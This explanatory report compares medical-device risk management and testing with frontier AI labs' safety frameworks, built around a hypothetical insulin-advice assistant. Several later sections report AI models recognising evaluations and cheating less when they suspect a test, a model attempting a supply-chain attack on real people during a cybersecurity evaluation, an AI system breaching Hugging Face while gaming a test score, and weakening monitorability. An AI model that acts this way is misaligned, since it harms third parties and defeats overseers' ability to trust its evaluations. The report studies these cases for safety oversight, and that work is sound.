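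People may benefit greatly from quick answers about insulin, especially at night or far from a clinic. But a developer that disclaims medical uses such as dosing has no intended use to which it can attribute those benefits. To count them, it would have to define the use and show that the benefits are real.

Before the first sale, the maker reviews whether it carried out the plan, and someone with the right authority signs a report. The maker also tells users about significant remaining risks. After release, it must actively collect information and reopen the file if a new hazard appears, a risk proves higher than estimated, the benefits no longer outweigh the risks, or safer technology becomes available. BSI lists information about similar products, even non-medical ones, among the sources, so the maker of an insulin app would have reason to study how general-purpose chatbots fail on the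 same questions.

### How harm sets the rigour of software development

Device makers use a second standard, IEC 62304, to decide how thoroughly to document and check their software. They place the software in one of three safety classes. According to MathWorks, a supplier of engineering software, the class depends on the worst hazardous situation that a malfunction could cause after external controls are considered. Class A software cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of injury. In class B the possible injury is not serious, and in class C it is serious or fatal.

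For all three classes, the maker plans the development, writes requirements and tests the complete system. For class B, it also documents the architecture, verifies each unit and tests how the units work together. For class C, it adds a detailed design of each unit. An insulin dose calculator would normally belong in class C. An external control, such as a pharmacist who approves every dose, might lower the class, but a warning from the same software would not count as external.

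These requirements fit a language model poorly. Engineers can divide a conventional calculator into units and check each one against its design, but nobody wrote a design for the billions of parameters in a language model. A maker could instead treat the whole model as one component, specify what it must do and put conventional software around it, such as UpDoc's fixed dose calculation.

The current text of IEC 62304 is the 2006 edition as amended in 2015 by IEC's *Amendment 1*, which clarified the classification rules and added requirements for older software. Johner Institute, a German consultancy, reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its draft of a second edition and might not publish it until 2029. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces the three classes with two levels, and the higher one combines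 classes B and C. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) cautions that a maker cannot use the draft to claim conformity.

### Why software failure rates are hard to estimate

Engineers can estimate how often a worn pump part will fail from data on other pumps. A software fault, by contrast, causes a failure every time someone enters the input that triggers it and at no other time, so the failure rate depends on how often users enter that input. The maker may not know this before release. IMDRF found no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of software failure and noted that usability complicates the estimate further.

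IMDRF suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1 and estimating the other factors where possible. For the assistant, this means assuming every answer is wrong. The invented figures then give 1,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/10, or 5,000 serious harms a week. This result shows how much the developer relies on the model being right and is not a forecast. Even with the later links in place, 1 in every 200 wrong answers would cause serious harm.

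The Johner Institute reads the similar rule in IEC 62304 more narrowly. It points out that the assumption serves only to choose the safety class, and that manufacturers tend to overlook the sentence explaining this. The two positions are compatible if the team keeps the 5,000 as a measure of dependence on the software and reports the 5 separately, as an estimate based on a measured error rate.

That error rate is in one respect easier to measure for a language model, because testers can ask it thousands of realistic questions and count the wrong answers. But the result holds only for that mix of questions. As an invented example, suppose that nine in ten questions are simple, with an error rate of 1 in 9,000, and the rest are complex, with an error rate of 9 in 1,000. The average error rate is 1 in 1,000. If the complex share rises to two in ten, the average almost doubles and serious harms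 rise from five to about nine a week, although the model has not changed.

Official guidance does not yet cover this case. In June 2026, ISO published a technical specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026).

### What the labs' frameworks cover

A lab's closest equivalent to a risk file is its frontier safety framework and the assessments it writes under it. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but some laws now require them. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

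| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Thresholds | Four descriptions of what AI systems could do or how people rely on them | "High" for worsening existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" for opening new ones | "Critical capability levels" for each risk |
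| Safeguards | Filters, access controls, monitoring and security, with published risk reports | Sufficient safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security against theft of the model, and a reviewed safety argument before release |
| Who may revise it | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The company |

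Anthropic's board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors. None of the three companies needs a regulator's approval to change its framework.

The labs' thresholds mostly concern what a model could do, whereas device makers estimate how often harm will occur. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For such systems, Anthropic plans to filter out dangerous requests, exempt trusted users from the filters, continually try to break its own safeguards, and protect the model from theft.

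The threshold for automated research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly the main cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the speed would fit two years of that progress into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9).

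Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026, in April and July, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision specified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. A device maker would recognize the problem with changing a criterion as the product approaches it. However, Anthropic publishes its changes and the reasons for them, and a poorly defined threshold is worth revising.

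Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner noted that the statements could both be true, since one concerned a model and the other the company's progress. But Anthropic's policy makes an outside review automatic only when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version of the report omits important information. A finding about expected progress may not trigger that review. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can require a public or private review.

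At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right.

### The end of Anthropic's unilateral pause commitment

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. This commitment is much like the rule in ISO 14971 that a maker must abandon a device whose risks it cannot make acceptable.

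Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one lab paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

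The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, but it has not yet matched their safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither promise covers the case that worries critics most, a close race in which some competitors are careless.

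Anthropic (2026) made explicit in an April revision that the company can still choose to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it did so in late November, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is evidence that a lab can slow down without a binding promise. It does not replace such a promise, which outsiders could rely on even when it became hard to keep.

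OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to several conditions. A device maker could not relax its requirements for this reason, and does not need to, because the FDA can keep the competitor's unsafe device off the market too. Anthropic argues that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers.

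### What each approach leaves out

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The insulin errors in the hypothetical example cause 260 serious injuries a year, one at a time and without an attacker. They could continue for years without crossing any of the thresholds in the table.

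The same gap exists for other harms from ordinary mistakes, such as poor advice to someone in a mental health crisis or a missed warning about taking two medicines together. OpenAI groups AI failures into misuse by people, misaligned AI and disruption of society, and acknowledges that they can affect anything from one person to all of humanity. An honest error about insulin fits these categories only loosely. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the company to estimate the rate of insulin errors, set a limit for them or have an executive accept the remaining risk, though Anthropic states that its usage policy and its research on social impacts address harms outside the framework. A lab could fill much of this gap with a risk file for each serious everyday use.

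The device method has trouble with deliberate misuse. ISO 14971 can include it, and although sabotage usually falls outside the analysis, BSI gives hacking as an example of sabotage that a maker can reasonably foresee. Estimating the probability is harder, because an attacker keeps trying until something works. In a hypothetical case where a random attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds once in 10,000 tries, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then reuse and share the method. IMDRF notes that security specialists often consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead of estimating the probability of harm, and a lab's risk file would need to do the same.

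A model that acts against its instructions is an even worse fit. Device engineers assume a faulty product does not behave better because someone is testing it. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate them. A low failure rate in testing could then mean the model is safe, or that it detected the test. ISO 14971 has no step for deciding between these explanations, and testing more of the same cases would not help. The labs' frameworks at least treat this as a separate risk.

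### Safety cases as a bridge

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the assistant, the main claim could be that dose answers cause at most one serious harm per 10 million questions. Two supporting claims would set upper bounds on how often answers are wrong and how often people act on wrong answers unchecked, using estimates from the risk file. A third would be that the team had found all the important routes to harm. The safety case could also include a claim about attackers or misaligned behaviour that can't be expressed as a single probability.

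Device makers already have some experience with safety cases. In 2014, after years of recalls and reports of injury, the FDA recommended them in submissions for infusion pumps, which include insulin pumps. Google DeepMind's framework also relies on safety cases, and Anthropic now expects developers at its higher thresholds to make a strong argument for safety instead of working through a fixed list of controls.

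Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much the same structure. Anthropic sets out eight main claims about the danger that misaligned models might cause a catastrophe. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. A reader can dispute a particular claim, which is harder to do with a system card that mainly lists test scores.

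The main criticism is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at MIT, has made this argument about safety cases in general. The standard example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

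Defenders of safety cases reply that this is a reason to write them differently. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter, focus them on the risks and rename them "risk cases". Others want independent reviewers to try to refute a safety case's argument before anyone relies on it. That reply is persuasive only if the reviewers have enough access and the authority to stop a release. Anthropic's rules for automatic outside reviews meet the first condition better than the second. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, cannot have a financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic still makes the decision.

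Reviewers would also have to check whether the supporting claims are independent. In its August report, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of the actual training, and an assessment of how the models behave. Anthropic rates some of these reasons as showing only that the problem is "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. It also admits that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If they do, the behavioural assessment would be much weaker evidence, and so would the experience with earlier models wherever it relies on similar tests.

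## Testing before release

The risk file for the hypothetical assistant uses invented figures for how often its answers are wrong, how often people act on them and how often someone is hurt. Before release, the developer must replace as many of these figures as possible with measurements. Device makers divide this work among verification, human factors testing and clinical validation, and a product can pass one and fail another.

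### What each kind of test establishes

Verification compares the product with its written requirements. Suppose one requirement is that no dose exceeds the doctor's maximum. A tester enters readings that call for doses just below, at and just above the maximum, and compares the output with separately calculated values. One run at each point is usually enough for a deterministic calculator, but testers have to ask a language model the same question many times and report a failure rate.

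In human factors testing, typical users carry out critical tasks, such as entering a reading or responding to a low-glucose warning, in realistic conditions while researchers record what goes wrong and ask why. These studies are small. The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 people from each user group. A mistake that 1 user in 10 would make has a 79% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, but one that 1 in 100 would make has only a 14% chance. Such a study can find common design faults but cannot measure rare ones. To estimate how many users act on a wrong answer without checking it (1 in 20 in the invented example), the developer would need several hundred participants. Asking the model more questions would not help, because the rate depends on how users behave.

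Clinical validation examines whether the product achieves its medical purpose in its intended patients. An insulin app could calculate every dose as specified, and patients could follow it perfectly, but their glucose could still stay too high because the dosing rule was too cautious. In a retrospective study, researchers run the product on existing patient records. In a prospective study, they enrol patients and then observe what happens. A randomized trial also randomly assigns some patients to a comparison group, which makes it easier to tell whether the product caused any improvement.

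### The evidence behind authorized AI devices

The FDA does not require a clinical study for every device, and many AI devices have reached the market without a published one. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 FDA authorizations of AI devices and found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%). It classed 148 as prospectively validated, and only 22 had evidence from a randomized trial.

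*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public record for 903 devices at the time the FDA authorized them. The record reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that none had been done for 218 (24%). The reported studies included 193 that were retrospective, 41 that were prospective and 12 that were randomized. Fewer than a third of the 505 devices had results broken down by sex.

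Both teams worked from public documents, and FDA reviewers may have seen more. A retrospective study can also be a reasonable choice for software that reads stored scans, as many of these devices do. Still, the numbers show that UpDoc's clearance without new clinical testing was not unusual, and they rule out a simple contrast between medical products proven in trials and AI models released without such proof.

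### The FDA's competency-based proposal

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considered how this kind of testing might work for generative AI. The agency acknowledged that device makers have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that for generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

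The FDA suggests evaluating generative AI devices in a way modelled on how medicine evaluates doctors. Doctors sit standardized exams, practise under supervision and undergo periodic reassessment, but no one tests them on every case they will ever see. A generative AI device would similarly go through benchmarking, meaning large numbers of tests without patients, followed by clinical confirmation. Because the FDA's paper is not guidance, manufacturers cannot yet rely on this scheme.

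Innolitics lists the ten benchmarking elements. The manufacturer would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk. The table's last column adds an invented test for an assistant that answers questions about insulin.

| Element | What the FDA would want tested | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | Recognizing emergencies in time, without false reassurance or needless alarm | A user mentions shaking and confusion in the middle of a question about dinner |
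| Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Resistance to manipulation and to gradual drift off topic, without refusing too much | A user claims to be a nurse in order to get a dose above the maximum |
| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | Avoiding false confidence about disputed or outdated information | A question depends on a guideline that has changed |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | A user has just started taking steroids, which raise blood glucose |
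| Information gathering and analysis | Asking follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion | A user asks for a dose without naming the insulin |
| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Dose arithmetic, unit conversion and implausible values | A user reports a reading of 7 with no unit, which is plausible in mmol/L but not in mg/dL |
| Communication and comprehension | Plain language, empathy and the risk that users trust the software too much | A user with limited reading skills explains the instruction back |
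| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | The same question arrives in 50 different wordings |
| Subgroup performance | Differences by population, dialect, accent and literacy | Speakers of several dialects ask the same question |
| Agentic competencies | Safe planning, noticing tool errors and stopping for a human before irreversible steps | A connected glucose sensor returns yesterday's reading |

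Refusing too often and sending everyone to the emergency department both count as failures here, so a developer could not pass by making the assistant decline all medical questions.

The FDA would evaluate the finished product as the maker intends to deploy it, including its instructions, filters and connected tools. Covington notes that the device manufacturer remains responsible for evaluating the product even when another company supplies the underlying model. The same model may ask for the missing insulin name in one app and guess in another whose instructions favour short answers. A lab's benchmark score for the model alone therefore cannot replace a test of a dosing app, or of the assistant with its memory and search switched on.

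The manufacturer would also fix its methods and acceptance criteria before testing. People independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer would judge the answers using written scoring rules that experts had checked or that followed clinical guidelines. A language model could also be the judge if it met the same standard of independence.

Good benchmark scores may not predict performance in a clinic. The FDA therefore described five kinds of clinical confirmation, which run from the least rigorous, with the least exposure of patients, to the most:

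1. Retrospective evaluation: testers run the device on information from real patients and may add synthetic cases where data is thin.
2. Shadow deployment: the device processes live cases, but nobody involved in the patient's care sees its output.
3. Standardized patient interactions: trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinician adjudication: clinicians judge how the device handled real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the device.
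5. Prospective study: researchers follow patients in a planned study, which may be a randomized trial.

Not every product would need a prospective study. How much confirmation a device needed would depend on where it fell on the two-axis risk grid. Advice about adjusting basal insulin already ranks high on that grid. The FDA also conceded that some of these studies might be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way, and asked how makers should choose the sample size.

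Another open question is what the results should be compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reports two candidates, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is the easier standard but could be a poor one for insulin, because an assistant's mistakes can reach a million people a week, far more than one doctor treats. But a user asking at 2 a.m. may have no clinician to ask, and if the alternative is a guess, even a product that falls short of the panel could reduce harm. A developer would need evidence about what its users do without the assistant before relying on that argument.

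The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, which would bring device regulation closer to iterative deployment. Innolitics strongly favours this and proposed something similar to the agency in 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests one version in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics is a consultancy that builds test systems for device makers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its argument is reasonable for frequent, minor errors but weaker for errors about insulin. At an invented error rate of 1 in 10,000, the assistant would give 100 wrong answers in its first week. Monitoring could reveal the problem quickly, but only after those answers had reached users.

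### What a system card reports

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) shows how a lab uses tests at the same point in a release. Both names refer to one model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The table gives the main results.

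| Area | Anthropic's conclusion | What followed at release |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon (threshold CB-1). It could not replace the rare experts needed for new ones (CB-2) | Fable 5.1 kept the biological safeguards of its predecessor, Fable 5 |
| Automated AI research | The model is well below Anthropic's own researchers and engineers | The risk rating stayed at "low" |
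| Alignment | The risk of catastrophic harm is "low", up from "very low" | Anthropic released the model with the higher rating |
| Cyberattacks | Its cyber capabilities are the strongest of any model Anthropic had released | Anthropic set its filters with a wider safety margin, so they block some harmless requests |
| Usage policy, user wellbeing and bias | Results were mixed compared with Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic released the model |

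When a device fails verification, the maker normally has to redesign it or justify the deviation. Crossing the CB-1 threshold instead determined which safeguards the general release needed, which is sensible for a capability that is also useful to honest researchers. For everyday harms, Anthropic's summary compares the model with an earlier one. That comparison doesn't establish whether the model is safe enough, because a model can do better than its predecessor and still be unsafe for a particular use, or do slightly worse and be safe enough.

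Anthropic attributed the change in the alignment rating to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The change did not come from a better or worse test score. A device maker would recognize this as reopening the risk file in response to experience.

Anthropic had set its thresholds for weapons beforehand, but in words rather than numbers. The system card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, shows how this worked in practice. Anthropic asked participants to use the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thirteen of the 16 participants in that task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored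 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that conclusion but objected that Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have changed it. He was also unconvinced that the method would detect a dangerous jump in advance. A device reviewer would also object to the missing threshold. If nobody has decided whether 20 working days or a feasibility score of 5 would change the conclusion, each new model can look like a small step from the last.

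He disagreed outright with Anthropic's decision on automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which may not be quite the same quantity. Even so, a rule for handling uncertainty would help. When a device maker has to show that a value is below a limit, it normally requires the upper end of the estimate to be below that limit. Under that rule, an estimate of 1.9 with an upper end of 3 would fail a limit of 2.

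### Who does the outside testing

METR also tested Mythos 5.1 before release, and Anthropic reported that the findings were consistent with a low risk from automated research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did not test that model. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 two months later. A lab that can choose whether to submit a model can leave outsiders without an independent result to compare with the previous one.

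Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes the common practice of giving outside testers only the final version of a model shortly before release. A misaligned model could do serious damage long before then, while employees are using it inside the company. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and a tester who sees only the model cannot examine them. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees. It is trying to become such an evaluator and would benefit from the change, but design controls follow a similar principle. They require reviews at planned points throughout development, because discovering some faults only in the finished product would be expensive.

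### How many questions are enough

The developer of the hypothetical assistant might want to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its insulin answers are wrong. The simplest plan is to draw *n* questions at random and pass the assistant only if it gets all of them right. If the true error rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is at the limit. Solving for *n* gives

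*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

With *p* = 1/10,000, the answer is 29,956 questions, or about 30,000. An assistant that erred once in 10,000 answers would have a 5% chance of answering that many without an error.

The limit should come from the risk file, in which 1 in 200 wrong answers led to serious harm and the developer accepted one serious harm per 10 million questions. Without other controls, the assistant could therefore give no more than 1 wrong answer in 50,000. Showing this would take about 150,000 questions with no failure. At the hypothetical error rate of 1 in 1,000, a test with 30,000 questions would produce about 30 errors, so the developer would learn quickly that the assistant was not ready.

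A zero-failure plan can also reject good products. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the target of 1 in 10,000, would still fail the 30,000-question test about one time in four. The developer can allow one failure, but it then needs about 47,000 questions for the same confidence. It has to choose that rule before testing and cannot keep adding questions until the result looks good. If it fixes an error, it has to retest on a fresh set of questions, because the repaired assistant may have improved only on the old ones.

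Somebody also has to grade the answers, and at two minutes each, 30,000 would take a clinician 1,000 hours. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) divides the methods into benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by another model, which trade rigour against practicality and scale. Innolitics suggests having experts grade perhaps 1,000 cases and using those cases to prepare a model that grades the rest, with human auditors accepting more than 95% of its decisions.

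That criterion could be misleading for rare errors. If 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, a judge that approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time and would never catch an error. The developer should instead plant answers that it knows are wrong and measure how many the judge finds. If the judge finds only half, 30,000 answers with no detected error support an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the error rate, instead of 1 in 10,000. If the judge and the assistant make the same mistake about an insulin, the judge may miss every answer affected by it.

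### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the test questions resemble real ones and are drawn independently. Both assumptions are harder to meet in open-ended use. Suppose a team writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times. It has 30,000 questions, but if the assistant handles every wording of a scenario in the same way, the test contains only 300 independent draws. A test with no failures would then support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate. Long conversations create a similar problem, because a mistake in the third message can affect every answer after it.

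Public medical benchmarks are also less reliable because a model may have learned from their questions and answers during training. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that developers of generative models typically cannot know everything in their training data. Innolitics reports that the agency's 2026 paper warns about this contamination, about tests so easy for current models that they no longer separate good models from bad ones, and about questions that do not represent real use.

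Labs have an advantage here because they can sample questions that people asked an earlier model, with suitable privacy protection. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI similarly ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a simulation resembles the FDA's shadow deployment and probably predicts how a model will behave on coding tasks at OpenAI better than invented scenarios would. But it doesn't show how the model would handle questions about insulin, and even a good sample of past questions goes out of date if people start asking a better model harder ones.

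The calculation also fails for adversarial users, because the 30,000 questions measure an average over typical use and an attacker looks for the one phrasing that works. An assistant with an average error rate of 1 in a million could still fail every time someone uses that phrasing. Testing for attacks is therefore a search, and its value depends on the testers' skill, time and access. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, meaning a way past the safeguards that has the most serious consequences. The company would have learned almost nothing more about that risk by adding 30,000 ordinary questions to its tests.

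### Models that recognize tests

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. This has become doubtful for language models, especially in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it a chance to break a rule. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

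That figure means that nearly all the evidence comes from situations in which the model could have changed its behaviour, though it does not show that the model did so. In the worst case for the invented assistant, the model is more careful with questions it identifies as possible tests, and only the remaining 4% reveal its normal behaviour. Only 1,200 of the 30,000 questions would then count, and finding no errors among them would support an upper limit on the error rate of 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000.

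The real loss for insulin questions would probably be smaller, because they look like ordinary requests and an arithmetic error may not depend on whether the model identifies the question as a likely test. But a neatly written case that contains every relevant fact could still look like an exam question and prompt a more careful answer than a hurried message from a phone would.

Anthropic measured whether its models behaved differently when they suspected a test. An investigator used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to review transcripts of automated behaviour audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2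 transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic said little about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without an estimate of these, readers cannot correct the other alignment results for the effect.

A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the finding tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and tested only one added line, the one that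 had seemed most revealing in earlier work. If the finding holds, a test that the model recognizes could understate cheating by a factor of about five.

Recognising a test does not excuse a model's bad behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, against real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

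If a model suspects it is being tested, a failure is still evidence of a problem, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety. Developers can partly address this by running the same scenario with and without signs of a test and reporting the difference. They can also replay real requests, although an agent may notice that its tools are simulated. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results show.

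Reading the model's written reasoning can help testers tell whether it suspected a test, but this method is also becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. For insulin, the developer can avoid part of the problem by moving the dose limit from the model to conventional software, which cannot recognize a test.

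## Releasing in stages

Tests before release cannot reveal everything a model will do in use, or how people will respond to its answers. A staged release, like GPT-2's, can reveal some of this, but it protects later users only if someone watches the results and has the authority to stop the release.

### Who can stop a release

A device company's own design reviewers are the first people who can delay a product. But they work for the company, and managers who want to launch may pressure them. The FDA does not answer to those managers. A company that sells a device without the authorization it needs usually breaks the law, even if every internal reviewer approved the design.

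At a lab, the decision to release a model normally stays inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, executives can reject the internal safety group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, can delay a release until the company resolves any safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. It also records why it accepts the remaining risk and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. A device maker would find both practices familiar. However, OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold partly by "holistic judgment", so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the same results should stop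 deployment. The rule also concerns severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths from a single incident, so the invented insulin errors would probably never trigger it.

OpenAI can also change its own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but dropped this position in its 2025 framework.

Labs sometimes pause their own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports one case from the summer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause model training. An AI system had caused the breach while trying to raise its score on a cybersecurity test.

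In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of its latest frontier model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

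The release pause has no set end date and lasts until the classifiers improve. Johnson's article treats it as a six-week delay, but the six weeks refer to a separate decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest part of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay.

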